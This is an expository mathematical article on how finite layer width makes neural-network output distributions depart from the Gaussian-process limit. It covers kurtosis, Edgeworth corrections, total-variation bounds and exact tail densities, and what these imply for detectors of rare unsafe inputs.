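# Finite-width corrections to the Gaussian-process prior of neural networks: predictive tails and the detection of rare unsafe inputs

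## What is the Gaussian-process prior of a neural network, and which tails are in question?

A neural network is a function computed by layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (its bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function φ. A common φ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The weights usually start out random, so an untrained network is a random function.

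When the layers are very wide, that random function behaves almost exactly like a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model for unknown functions that reduces prediction to matrix algebra. Networks of finite width only approximate a Gaussian process. The error is small for typical outputs of a wide network, but it can be large relative to the tiny probabilities of extreme outputs. A safety monitor that has to pick one dangerous query out of millions is designed to work with those extreme values.

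### Random weights and the prior over functions

Take an input x with d components and a network with L hidden layers of N units each. Write $z^l_i(x)$ for the weighted sum arriving at unit i after l hidden layers:

$$z^0_i(x)=b^0_i+\sum_{k=1}^{d}W^0_{ik}\,x_k,\qquad z^l_i(x)=b^l_i+\sum_{j=1}^{N}W^l_{ij}\,\phi\big(z^{l-1}_j(x)\big),\quad l=1,\dots,L.$$

The output is $f(x)=z^L(x)$, which we take to be a single number for simplicity. All weights and biases are independent Gaussian draws with mean zero. The biases have variance $\sigma_b^2$, the first-layer weights $\sigma_w^2/d$, and all later weights $\sigma_w^2/N$. Dividing by $N$ keeps the variance of each sum from growing with the width.

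Neal (1994), in *Priors for Infinite Networks*, argued that a distribution over weights has no direct meaning for the person who chooses it. The prior over functions that this distribution implies deserves examination instead.

A Bayesian then treats the training data D as evidence about the weights θ. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density p(θ) by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed targets given the weights, and rescales the product into a posterior density p(θ | D). The prediction at a new input x\* averages over all the networks that remain plausible:

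$$p(y^*\mid x^*,D)=\int p(y^*\mid x^*,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta .$$

Ordinary gradient descent produces one θ and does not compute the average. At finite width, the integral for this average has no closed form, and approximating it by sampling is slow. Neal (2022), in *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, reported that 500 sampling iterations took 11 days on one graphics processor for an image classifier with 239,370 parameters, which is very small by current standards.

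### Why wide networks are nearly Gaussian

With one hidden layer, the output at a given x is a bias plus N terms of the form $W_j\,\phi(z_j(x))$. These terms are independent and identically distributed, with mean zero and a finite variance proportional to 1/N, so by the central limit theorem their sum approaches a Gaussian as N grows. By the same reasoning, the outputs at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian, so the limiting random function is by definition a Gaussian process.

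The Gaussian limit depends on the weight distribution as well as on width. Neal also considered output weights drawn from distributions without a finite variance, such as the Cauchy. The ordinary central limit theorem then fails, a few units still have a noticeable influence on the output however many units there are, and the infinite-width limit is non-Gaussian with heavy tails.

The 1994 report became a chapter of *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (Neal, 1996), the book that later authors usually cite for the result. In *Computing with infinite networks*, Williams soon derived the covariances in closed form for certain nonlinearities, which made it possible to predict with the infinite network directly.

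Two decades later, Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017) extended the result to deep networks in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*. They let the layers become infinitely wide one after another, so that every layer receives input that is already Gaussian. In real networks all the layers are finite at once, and the one-layer argument no longer holds. Units in the second hidden layer are uncorrelated, but they depend on the same random quantities below them. As Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2021) stress in *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks*, uncorrelated units need not be independent unless they are jointly Gaussian.

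*Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) closed this gap with a central limit theorem for exchangeable variables, whose joint distribution stays the same under any reordering. In the paper's theorem, all hidden layers widen together, possibly at different rates, while L stays fixed. The nonlinearity must be continuous and lie within a linear envelope, $|\phi(u)|\le c+m|u|$, as ReLU and the other common choices do.

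### The kernel and the posterior

A Gaussian process with mean zero has only one ingredient left to specify, its covariance function or kernel K(x, x′). For the network above, the kernel follows from a recursion through the layers:

$$K^0(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\,\frac{x\cdot x'}{d},\qquad K^l(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(u)\,\phi(u')\big],$$

where (u, u′) is a pair of zero-mean Gaussians with variances $K^{l-1}(x,x)$ and $K^{l-1}(x',x')$ and covariance $K^{l-1}(x,x')$. For ReLU the expectation has a closed form:

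$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(u)\,\phi(u')\big]=\frac{\tau\,\tau'}{2\pi}\,\big((\pi-\vartheta)\cos\vartheta+\sin\vartheta\big),$$

where τ and τ′ are the standard deviations of u and u′, and $\cos\vartheta$ is the correlation between them. Setting x = x′ gives $\vartheta=0$ and $K^l(x,x)=\sigma_b^2+\tfrac12\sigma_w^2K^{l-1}(x,x)$. This explains why practitioners like $\sigma_w^2=2$ with zero biases: the output variance then neither grows nor shrinks with depth.

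Now suppose there are n training inputs with a vector of targets t, each equal to the function value plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. Let **K** be the n × n matrix of kernel values among the training inputs and **k**\* the vector of kernel values between them and x\*. The output at x\* has a Gaussian posterior with mean and variance

$$\mu(x^*)=\mathbf{k}_*^{\top}(\mathbf{K}+\sigma_\varepsilon^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{t},\qquad v(x^*)=K(x^*,x^*)-\mathbf{k}_*^{\top}(\mathbf{K}+\sigma_\varepsilon^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_* .$$

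These formulas contain no weights. The variance doesn't depend on the targets either, so with fixed kernel settings the model's uncertainty at x\* depends on the training inputs but not on their labels. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) proved in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* that the exact posterior of a finite Bayesian network converges to the one these formulas describe as the width grows. The mean and variance also converge under an extra condition.

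### Cumulants, kurtosis and tail probabilities

The cumulants $\kappa_1,\kappa_2,\dots$ of a random variable X are the coefficients in the series $\log\mathbb{E}[e^{sX}]=\sum_r\kappa_r s^r/r!$. The first is the mean and the second the variance. For a Gaussian the left-hand side is a quadratic in s, so every cumulant from the third on is zero. Non-zero higher cumulants therefore measure departure from a Gaussian. A network output at one input has zero odd cumulants before training, because flipping the sign of the last layer's weights and bias turns f into −f and leaves the prior unchanged. The first cumulant that can register finite width in the shape of this distribution is thus the fourth, which for a zero-mean variable is

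$$\kappa_4=\mathbb{E}[X^4]-3\,\mathbb{E}[X^2]^2 .$$

Dividing by the squared variance gives the excess kurtosis, $\kappa_4/\kappa_2^2$.

A tail probability is the chance of landing more than t standard deviations σ from the mean. For a Gaussian, counting both sides, it falls very quickly:

| Distance from the mean | Gaussian probability | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 0.0027 | 370 |
| 4σ | 0.000063 | 16,000 |
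| 6σ | 0.000000002 | 500 million |

A distribution has a heavier tail than a Gaussian when its tail probabilities exceed these values at large t. Such distributions often have positive excess kurtosis, but positive excess kurtosis does not guarantee a heavier tail. For example, a variable that equals 0 with probability 0.9 and +1 or −1 with probability 0.05 each has an excess kurtosis of 7. It falls beyond 3σ with probability 0.1 but never beyond 4σ, because its extreme values are only about 3.2 standard deviations from the mean. Kurtosis is an average over the whole distribution, so it does not determine the tail probability at a particular distance.

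The limit theorems have a similar gap. They establish convergence in distribution, meaning that for any fixed threshold the absolute difference between the network's tail probability and the Gaussian one approaches zero. If the true probability of a 6σ output were a thousand times the Gaussian value, the absolute difference would still be only about two in a million.

Experiments on the limit mostly concern the bulk too. Matthews and colleagues passed ten random inputs through 2,000 random networks and compared the outputs with 2,000 draws from the limiting process. The distance between the two samples shrank with width and, at a given width, grew with depth. But 2,000 Gaussian draws contain on average 0.13 values beyond 4σ at any one input, so a test of this size gives almost no information about the far tail. They also ran full Bayesian inference for networks with three hidden layers of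 50 units on six small datasets. On five, the networks agreed closely with the Gaussian process in posterior means, error bars or likelihoods. On the sixth, a yacht-hull resistance dataset with the most input dimensions, the finite network predicted better.

### Tails over networks and tails over inputs

"The tail of the network's output" can refer to at least three distributions.

- **Prior output at one input.** The input stays fixed and the weights vary according to the prior. Noci and colleagues call this the prior predictive distribution, and they found it heavier-tailed in deeper networks and closer to Gaussian in wider ones.
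- **Posterior predictive output at one input.** The input stays fixed and the weights vary according to the posterior, so only networks compatible with the training data count.
- **Score across inputs.** One network stays fixed and the inputs vary. A deployed model is a single network facing a stream of queries, so a detector's false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary inputs it flags, belongs here.

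*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses terms from statistical physics, calling an average over inputs for one given set of weights *quenched* and an average over the choice of weights *annealed*. Its algorithms take the weights of a particular network and estimate its behaviour on random inputs, whereas much of deep learning theory studies annealed averages. Both literatures use cumulants, so the two kinds are easy to confuse. A fourth cumulant over weights and a fourth cumulant over inputs are different numbers, and either can be zero while the other is large.

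A network with one hidden unit, no nonlinearity and no biases is enough to show that the three differ. It computes f(x) = v·u·x from a single number x.

First let u and v be standard Gaussian draws. At x = 1 the prior output is the product uv. *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the density of this product involves a modified Bessel function. Its tail falls roughly like $e^{-|f|}$, far more slowly than a Gaussian's, and its excess kurtosis is 6. One exact observation of f(1) determines uv and therefore every other output, so the posterior has no tail. For any fixed u and v, Gaussian inputs give Gaussian outputs.

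If u is now fixed at 1, only v is random, and the prior output at each input is exactly Gaussian. The posterior output is also Gaussian if the observations have Gaussian noise. But if the inputs follow a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails, the outputs of every network also have exponential tails across inputs, and increasing the width would not remove them.

The last set-up keeps u = 1 and returns to Gaussian inputs, but the data now come from an unreliable sensor. With probability 0.99 the sensor reports f(1) exactly, and otherwise it reports an unrelated standard Gaussian number. If it reads 0, the posterior for f(1) puts probability 0.99 on exactly 0 and spreads the remaining 0.01 over the original standard Gaussian. This posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1 and is extremely heavy-tailed, although the prior and the distribution of outputs across inputs are both Gaussian.

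| Set-up | Prior, beyond 4σ | Posterior, beyond 4σ | Across inputs, beyond 4σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random weights, exact data | 0.65% | none | 0.006% |
| One random weight, Laplace inputs | 0.006% | 0.006% | 0.35% |
| One random weight, faulty sensor | 0.006% | 0.69% | 0.006% |

Only the 0.65 per cent is a finite-width effect. The other two heavy tails come from the inputs and the noise model, and would also appear in an infinitely wide network.

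### Unfamiliar inputs and unsafe inputs

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike those the model was trained on. An OOD detector computes a score for each input and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, point out that OOD has no universal mathematical definition. They treat an input as OOD if it is improbable under the density p(x) of the training inputs or falls outside its support, but they don't claim that this is the right definition.

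The posterior variance v(x\*) is a natural candidate for the score because, with a kernel that decays with distance, **k**\* goes to zero far from the training data and the variance returns to its prior value. Other models need not behave this way. D'Angelo and Henning imagine a model class containing just two functions that differ everywhere. Once the data have identified the right one, no uncertainty remains, even in regions with no training points. Lee and colleagues found that the Gaussian-process variance was highly correlated with error on held-out images, but those images came from the same source as the training set, so the result is weak evidence about unfamiliar ones.

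Whether an input is unsafe depends on the consequences of answering it, which the density p(x) does not measure. A recipe request in a dialect absent from the training data is OOD but harmless. A request for help culturing a pathogen may look much like thousands of ordinary biology questions in the training set, in which case even a perfect OOD detector would let it through. Rarity is a third property, since an input can appear once in a million queries and still be quite typical in form.

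The question about finite width therefore has two parts. The first is whether finite width changes the tails of a network's predictive distribution, before and after conditioning on data, by enough to matter at the small probabilities of interest. The second is whether such a change would make a detector that runs on one fixed network flag different inputs. A change in the tails does not by itself imply a change in which inputs are flagged. In the network with two random weights, the prior probability of a 4σ output is about a hundred times the Gaussian value, but an extreme draw of uv multiplies every output of that network by the same factor, so the ranking of inputs by |f(x)| does not depend on the draw.

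## What does finite width add at order 1/N?

In the network with two random weights, f = v·u is exactly Gaussian for any given u, with variance u². The heavy tail of f comes entirely from the randomness of u. Every network with Gaussian weights has the same structure in its last layer, whatever its width and depth, and a short derivation from this structure gives the leading finite-width correction.

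### A Gaussian with a random variance

Take one input x and hold all the weights below the output layer fixed. The activations $\phi(z^{L-1}_j(x))$ are then ordinary numbers, and the output is a sum of independent Gaussian weights multiplied by those numbers, plus a Gaussian bias. Such a sum is exactly Gaussian at any N. Its variance is

$$S=\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\phi\big(z^{L-1}_j(x)\big)^2 .$$

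When the lower weights vary again, S becomes a random variable, and the output has the same distribution as $\sqrt{S}\,Z$, where Z is a standard Gaussian independent of S. With several inputs, S becomes a random covariance matrix. Nica and Ortmann (2026), in *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks*, show that all of the non-Gaussianity arises because this matrix fluctuates around its mean.

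Because S is an average of N terms, it typically strays from its mean by an amount of order $N^{-1/2}$, so its variance is of order 1/N. The fourth moment of the output is $3\,\mathbb{E}[S^2]$, since $\mathbb{E}[Z^4]=3$, and therefore

$$\kappa_4=3\,\mathbb{E}[S^2]-3\,\mathbb{E}[S]^2=3\,\mathrm{Var}(S).$$

The excess kurtosis is $3\,\mathrm{Var}(S)/\mathbb{E}[S]^2$, which is also of order 1/N. When the output weights are Gaussian, it is never negative, and it is zero only if S is constant. For example, S is constant if φ(u) is the sign of u, because every squared activation equals 1. The output at any one input is then exactly Gaussian, even with a single hidden unit. The outputs at two inputs are still not jointly Gaussian, because their covariance depends on products of signs that vary between draws of the weights.

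With one hidden layer and no biases, the $z^0_j$ are independent Gaussians with a common variance, and the relative variance of S is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(S)}{\mathbb{E}[S]^2}=\frac1N\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[\phi^4]}{\mathbb{E}[\phi^2]^2}-1\right).$$

For a linear network, φ(u) = u, the bracket is 3 − 1 = 2. ReLU sets half the values to zero, which halves both moments and so doubles the ratio to 6, making the bracket 6 − 1 = 5. The excess kurtosis is therefore 6/N for a linear network and 15/N for a ReLU network. Setting N = 1 in the linear formula gives 6, which matches the excess kurtosis of the product uv.

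### Cumulants of every order

The same argument gives all the higher cumulants. Averaging over Z for a given S yields $\mathbb{E}[e^{isf}]=\mathbb{E}[e^{-s^2S/2}]$. Taking logarithms of both sides and matching powers of s gives

$$\kappa_{2k}(f)=(2k-1)!!\;\kappa_k(S),\qquad (2k-1)!!=1\cdot3\cdot5\cdots(2k-1).$$

Nica and Ortmann prove the general version, which covers any collection of units and inputs and sums over all the ways to pair the 2k outputs.

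The k-th cumulant of an average of N independent terms is of order $N^{1-k}$, so the fourth cumulant of the output is of order 1/N, the sixth of order 1/N² and the eighth of order 1/N³. This follows directly for one hidden layer, where the terms are independent. The terms are dependent in deeper networks, but Hanin (2022) proved in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* that the dependence is too weak to change these orders. The theorem covers joint cumulants of the output and its derivatives at any finite set of inputs, for nonlinearities that grow no faster than a polynomial. It holds at fixed depth, with constants that depend on the layer.

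### How the fluctuation builds up with depth

Yaida (2019), in *Non-Gaussian processes and neural networks at finite widths*, was the first to follow the fourth cumulant from layer to layer. For a single input the calculation is short. Write $S^l$ for the random variance of the units $z^l_i(x)$. At l = 0 it equals $K^0(x,x)$ and does not fluctuate. Given $S^{l-1}$, the units one layer down are independent Gaussians with that variance, and $S^l$ averages a function of them. Splitting its variance into the part that remains at a given $S^{l-1}$ and the part due to $S^{l-1}$ itself gives

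$$\mathrm{Var}(S^l)=\frac{\sigma_w^4}{N}\,\mathrm{Var}\big[\phi(u)^2\big]+\left(\frac{dK^l}{dK^{l-1}}\right)^{2}\mathrm{Var}(S^{l-1})+O(N^{-2}),$$

where u is Gaussian with variance $K^{l-1}(x,x)$ and the derivative comes from the infinite-width kernel recursion. Each layer adds some sampling noise, because it has only N units, and passes on the noise it receives, multiplied by the squared derivative. Yaida derived the equivalent recursion for several inputs and general nonlinearities, at a physicist's level of rigour. Hanin later proved the single-input recursion and added those for the sixth and eighth cumulants.

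Linear and ReLU networks without biases need no approximation. Both functions satisfy φ(cu) = cφ(u) for positive c, so the scale $S^{l-1}$ factors out of the average:

$$S^{l}=S^{l-1}\cdot\frac{\sigma_w^2}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\phi(G_j)^2,\qquad G_j\ \text{independent standard Gaussians}.$$

The final variance is a product of L independent factors. The mean square of each factor, divided by its squared mean, is 1 + 2/N for a linear network and 1 + 5/N for ReLU. These ratios multiply, so at every width and depth

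$$\text{excess kurtosis}=3\left[\left(1+\tfrac{2}{N}\right)^{L}-1\right]\ \text{(linear)},\qquad 3\left[\left(1+\tfrac{5}{N}\right)^{L}-1\right]\ \text{(ReLU)}.$$

The value of $\sigma_w^2$ drops out, because without biases it only rescales the output.

| Excess kurtosis at one input | L = 2 | L = 4 | L = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, N = 100 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| ReLU, N = 100 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 1.43 |
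| ReLU, N = 100, first order only (15L/N) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| ReLU, N = 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

For large N the factor $(1+5/N)^L$ is close to $e^{5L/N}$, so the kurtosis depends almost entirely on the ratio L/N, which Hanin calls the effective depth of the network. A ReLU network with 80 hidden layers of 1,000 units has an excess kurtosis of 1.47, nearly the same as one with 8 layers of 100. The table also shows that the first-order formula increasingly underestimates the kurtosis as L/N grows. Once the ratio is of order one, every power of 1/N contributes about equally, and the output is no longer close to Gaussian at any width.

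Other nonlinearities have different constants. For the hyperbolic tangent with zero biases and $\sigma_w^2=1$, the setting that keeps signals stable through many layers, Hanin's result implies an excess kurtosis of about 2L/N when L and N are both large, less than a seventh of the ReLU value. Whether a network of width 1,000 is nearly Gaussian therefore depends on its depth and nonlinearity.

If the layers have different widths, the sum of the reciprocal widths replaces L/N. Yaida tested the theory by passing one image of a handwritten digit through a million random networks with hidden layers of n and 2n units. The predicted and sampled output distributions agreed down to n of about 10 for linear networks and 30 for ReLU networks. The first-order formula gives excess kurtoses of 0.9 and 0.75 at those widths, so the expansion remained accurate even when the distribution was quite far from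 Gaussian. But a million Gaussian draws contain only about 63 values beyond 4σ, so the agreement mostly concerns the bulk of the distribution.

### What different outputs and inputs share

All the outputs of a network with several outputs use the same last hidden layer, and at a given input they have the same S. They are uncorrelated, but they tend to be large together: the covariance of the squares of two outputs is Var(S). Nica and Ortmann approximate the ratio of the joint density of two such outputs, scaled to unit variance, to the product of their separate densities by

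$$1+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(S)}{4}\,(x^2-1)(y^2-1).$$

For a ReLU network with four hidden layers of 64 units, Var(S) is 0.35. By the formula, the two outputs are then about 1.8 times as likely to both lie near 2σ as they would be if they were independent. They are independent in the Gaussian-process limit.

How far the fluctuation carries over from one input to another depends on how similar they are. Nica and Ortmann solved the linear case exactly. For two inputs with unit variance and correlation ρ, the random variances S(x, x) and S(x′, x′) have a covariance of about 2Lρ²/N. For orthogonal inputs this leading term vanishes and only a term of order 1/N² remains. In a ReLU network, the covariance is positive at order 1/N even for orthogonal inputs, because the layers make them positively correlated as they pass through the network. A draw of the weights that inflates the output at one input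 therefore tends to inflate it at similar inputs, and the two-weight network is the extreme case of this.

Finite width can also shift the covariance. If the kernel recursion is nonlinear in the incoming variance, averaging over a fluctuating $S^{l-1}$ moves the mean of $S^l$ away from $K^l$ by an amount of order 1/N. For ReLU without biases, the recursion at a single input is linear, so the variance equals its infinite-width value exactly, but the covariance between two different inputs still shifts. To first order in 1/N, the finite-width prior differs from the Gaussian process by a small change in the kernel and a nonzero fourth cumulant.

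### The corrected density

The density of the output is an average of Gaussian densities over the distribution of S. Scale the output so that $\mathbb{E}[S]=1$, and write $p_S(z)$ for the Gaussian density with variance S. This density obeys the heat equation, $\partial p_S/\partial S=\tfrac12\,\partial^2p_S/\partial z^2$, so two derivatives with respect to S amount to a quarter of the fourth derivative with respect to z. Expand $p_S$ around S = 1 and average. The linear term vanishes, because S − 1 has mean zero, and the quadratic term leaves

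$$p(z)\approx p_1(z)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(S)}{8}\,\frac{\partial^4p_1}{\partial z^4}=\frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\left[1+\frac{\kappa_4}{24}\big(z^4-6z^2+3\big)\right].$$

This is the Edgeworth expansion cut off after its first correction. The bracketed polynomial is the fourth Hermite polynomial, which is positive for |z| below 0.74, negative between 0.74 and 2.33, and positive above 2.33. Finite width thus moves probability from the shoulders of the distribution to the peak and the tails. For a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 units, the corrected density is 3.8 per cent above the Gaussian at the centre, 7.7 per cent below it at 1.7σ and 38 per cent above it at 3σ.

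The formula can take negative values, in which case it is not a probability density. The polynomial reaches its minimum of −6 at $z=\pm\sqrt3$, so the formula is negative there once $\kappa_4$ exceeds 4. In a ReLU network of width 100, this first happens at 18 hidden layers. Mathematicians therefore treat the corrected law as a signed measure, which may assign negative values to some events.

The correction for one hidden layer goes back to Antognini (2019), *Finite size corrections for neural network Gaussian processes*. The paper's experiment sampled 100 million random ReLU networks with 128 hidden units and uniformly distributed weights, all at the single input x = 1, and compared the cumulative distribution of their outputs with a Gaussian one. The difference had the shape that a fourth-Hermite correction implies. The experiment needed this many samples because the two cumulative distributions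 differ by at most about 0.0006. The excess kurtosis here, with uniform weights, is 3.48/N, less than a quarter of the value for Gaussian weights. In further runs with widths from 8 to 148, the correction fell as $N^{-1.07}$, close to the predicted 1/N.

Two other papers extend the correction to many inputs at once so that it can be used for inference. Naveh, Ben David and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting the Outputs of Finite Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Gradients*, write an Edgeworth expansion for the prior over functions, keep only its second and fourth cumulants, and use these to predict the outputs of trained networks. *Bayesian inference with finitely wide neural networks* (2023) builds a multivariate Edgeworth prior for shallow networks. Its correction is a differential operator acting on a Gaussian, which makes it easier to derive the marginal and conditional distributions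 that regression requires.

### How accurate is the correction?

Two theorems from 2026 measure the error in total variation distance. For two distributions P and Q this is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event:

$$d_{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_B|P(B)-Q(B)|=\tfrac12\int|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz .$$

To first order, the total variation distance between the distribution of the output at one input and a Gaussian of equal variance is $0.058\,\kappa_4$, or 0.018 for the ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 units. The two distributions differ most in the probability they assign to outputs between 0.74σ and 2.33σ from the mean, counting both sides. Outputs beyond 2.33σ contribute only about a tenth of the integrated absolute difference between the densities.

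Nica and Ortmann fix the depth, a finite set of inputs and a finite number of units, and let N grow. They assume a non-degenerate limiting kernel and a nonlinearity of at most polynomial growth. Earlier work had shown that a Gaussian with the network's true covariance has an error of order 1/N. Adding the fourth-order Hermite term reduces the error to order 1/N². The proof extends the expansion in S from above, where the next terms involve the third and fourth central moments of S, both of order 1/N². In simulations of ReLU networks of width 100, with nearly 17 million samples per depth, the corrected density matched the samples better than the Gaussian did at L = 2, 4 and 8.

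Hanin's earlier expansion applies to averages of continuous functions of the output, but a tail probability is the average of a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold. The new bounds apply to tail probabilities because they use total variation distance, which covers every event.

Celli (2026), in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Edgeworth Expansions for Multivariate Neural Network Outputs*, obtained a more general result in May, five months before Nica and Ortmann's paper. For every whole number m, an expansion with Hermite polynomials up to degree 4m − 2 has an error of at most a constant times $N^{-m}$. If the expansion starts from a Gaussian with the network's mean covariance, the error is also at least another constant times $N^{-m}$, so the rate cannot be improved. Nica and Ortmann reach the m = 2 rate, 1/N², with the fourth-order term alone, and they also give a recursion for its coefficient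 in deep networks.

Adding terms to the expansion does not always improve the approximation at a given width. Celli plotted the estimated output density of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network against successive expansions. At width 20, the fourth-order correction improved on the Gaussian. Celli used width 1,000 for an expansion that included the eighth Hermite polynomial, explaining that the polynomial's oscillations would dominate the result at smaller widths.

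The plot probably exaggerates the problem, because the coefficient printed for the eighth-order term is of order 1/N, while the paper's general formula gives one of order 1/N², roughly 25/(128N²). At width 20, the printed coefficient would change the density at the centre by about 400 per cent, while the one from the formula would change it by about 7 per cent. The general point still holds, since Edgeworth series usually diverge if one keeps adding terms at a fixed N.

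### Why a small total variation distance says little about rare events

Total variation bounds the absolute error in a probability, so, like convergence in distribution, it still allows a very large relative error for a rare event. A threshold that an output should cross once in a million draws of the weights lies at 4.9σ under a Gaussian. If the constant in the 1/N² bound were 1, the probability computed from the corrected density at N = 100 could be wrong by up to 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the true value. Guaranteeing this probability to within 10 per cent requires a total variation distance of at most 10⁻⁷, which would take a width of about 3,200. The true constant depends on the depth, the inputs and the nonlinearity, so the required width may be far larger. For the uncorrected Gaussian, the distance in a ReLU network is about 0.87L/N, so the same guarantee would need a width of nearly nine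 million times the depth L.

These numbers are what the bounds can guarantee, and the actual error in the tail may be much smaller. Celli's lower bound does not determine the tail error, because it shows that some event has an error of order $N^{-m}$ but does not identify the event. There is still reason to distrust the correction this far out, because it should be small relative to the Gaussian probability, but for the ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 units, the Hermite term at 4.9σ adds 6.7 times that probability.

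## How heavy are the exact tails?

For linear networks and for ReLU networks without biases, the distribution of the output at a single input is known exactly at every finite width and depth, so no expansion is needed. Its far tails are always heavier than a Gaussian's. Depth determines the form of their decay, which takes over at a distance that depends on width.

### One linear hidden layer

Let φ(u) = u, with one hidden layer and no biases, and scale the weights so that the output has variance 1. The random variance S is then an average of N squared standard Gaussians. A sum of N such squares has a chi-squared distribution with N degrees of freedom, written $\chi^2_N$, so the output has the distribution of

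$$f=\sqrt{S}\,Z,\qquad S=\chi^2_N/N .$$

A variable with Student's t distribution, the textbook example of a heavy-tailed distribution, is a Gaussian divided by the same square root. Its tail falls only as a power of z because the denominator can come close to zero. In the network, the Gaussian is multiplied by the square root, and large values of S are exponentially rare.

Averaging over S gives the characteristic function

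$$\mathbb{E}[e^{isf}]=\Big(1+\frac{s^2}{N}\Big)^{-N/2},$$

which approaches the Gaussian's $e^{-s^2/2}$ as N grows. At N = 2 it belongs to a Laplace distribution, with density $e^{-\sqrt2|z|}/\sqrt2$. As Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2021), in *Exact marginal prior distributions of finite Bayesian neural networks*, point out, the output of a network of width N is distributed like a sum of N/2 independent Laplace variables. Inverting the characteristic function gives the density:

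$$p(z)=\frac{\sqrt{N/\pi}}{\Gamma(N/2)}\left(\frac{\sqrt N|z|}{2}\right)^{(N-1)/2}K_{(N-1)/2}\big(\sqrt N|z|\big).$$

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers, and K is the modified Bessel function of the second kind. For large x, K(x) falls like $e^{-x}/\sqrt{x}$, so the far tail of the output is proportional to $|z|^{N/2-1}e^{-\sqrt N|z|}$, which is exponential at every finite width.

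An output of size z can come from a large Z, a large S or some of both. To leading order, the most probable combination minimises the total cost in log-probability:

$$-\log p(z)\approx\min_S\left[\frac{z^2}{2S}+\frac N2\,(S-1-\log S)\right],\qquad S_{\min}=\tfrac12\Big(1+\sqrt{1+4z^2/N}\Big).$$

At N = 100, a 6σ output typically comes from a network with S near 1.28, and a 10σ output from one with S near 1.62. When |z| is much smaller than √N, S stays close to 1 and the exponent is nearly the Gaussian z²/2. When |z| is much larger than √N, S grows like |z|/√N, and the two terms in the exponent contribute equally to a total of √N|z|.

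The tail therefore becomes exponential at around √N standard deviations. At N = 100 that means 10σ, where the two-sided tail probability is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. The Gaussian probability is more than 100,000 times smaller, but a deviation this large will never occur in practice under either distribution. The tail starts to exceed the Gaussian well before this point, so the exponential law describes the extreme end of a gradual change.

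The same trade-off governs deeper networks and multiple inputs. Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (2026), in *Beyond NNGP*, study it with large-deviation theory, which describes the exponential rate at which the probabilities of atypical events vanish. For outputs of order √N, the probability falls like $e^{-N I}$. The rate I is the minimum, over kernels, of the sum of two terms. The first measures how unlikely the output is given the kernel, and the second measures how unlikely the kernel is. A Gaussian process has a fixed kernel, so only the first term applies. In their experiments with one hidden layer, this theory captured the non-Gaussian tails of moderately wide networks.

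### Exact densities for deep networks

In a deep linear network, S is a product of L independent factors, each distributed as $\chi^2_N/N$. The Mellin transform, which takes a positive random variable X to the function $\mathbb{E}[X^{s-1}]$, is convenient here because the transform of a product of independent variables is the product of their transforms.

A Meijer G-function is a very general special function with many parameters. The form that matters here has a simple Mellin transform:

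$$\int_0^\infty t^{s-1}\,G(t\mid b_1,\dots,b_q)\,dt=\Gamma(b_1+s)\cdots\Gamma(b_q+s).$$

With one parameter equal to zero it is $e^{-t}$, and with two parameters it is a Bessel function multiplied by a power of t. In general it is, up to scaling, the density of a product of independent gamma variables, as *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (2022) notes. The chi-squared distribution is a special case of the gamma. In this notation the output density of a deep linear network is

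$$p(z)=C\;G\!\left(\frac{N^Lz^2}{2^{L+1}}\,\Big|\;0,\tfrac{N-1}{2},\dots,\tfrac{N-1}{2}\right),$$

with (N − 1)/2 repeated L times and C a normalising constant. Noci and colleagues derived the same result independently in the same year.

ReLU networks reduce to linear ones. Each hidden unit receives a positive or a negative input with equal probability, and a negative input switches it off. The number of active units in a layer therefore follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N coin tosses. Given these numbers $k_1,\dots,k_L$, the active units form a linear network with those widths. The output density is a mixture:

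$$p_{\text{ReLU}}(z)=p_0\,\delta(z)+\sum_{k_1=1}^{N}\cdots\sum_{k_L=1}^{N}\left[\prod_{l=1}^{L}2^{-N}\binom{N}{k_l}\right]p_{\text{lin}}(z;k_1,\dots,k_L),\qquad p_0=1-(1-2^{-N})^L.$$

The linear networks in the sum have the same weight variances as the original network. The term $p_0\,\delta(z)$ is a point mass at zero for draws in which some layer has no active units, so the output is zero. This happens in 23 per cent of draws with four layers of four units, and essentially never at width 100.

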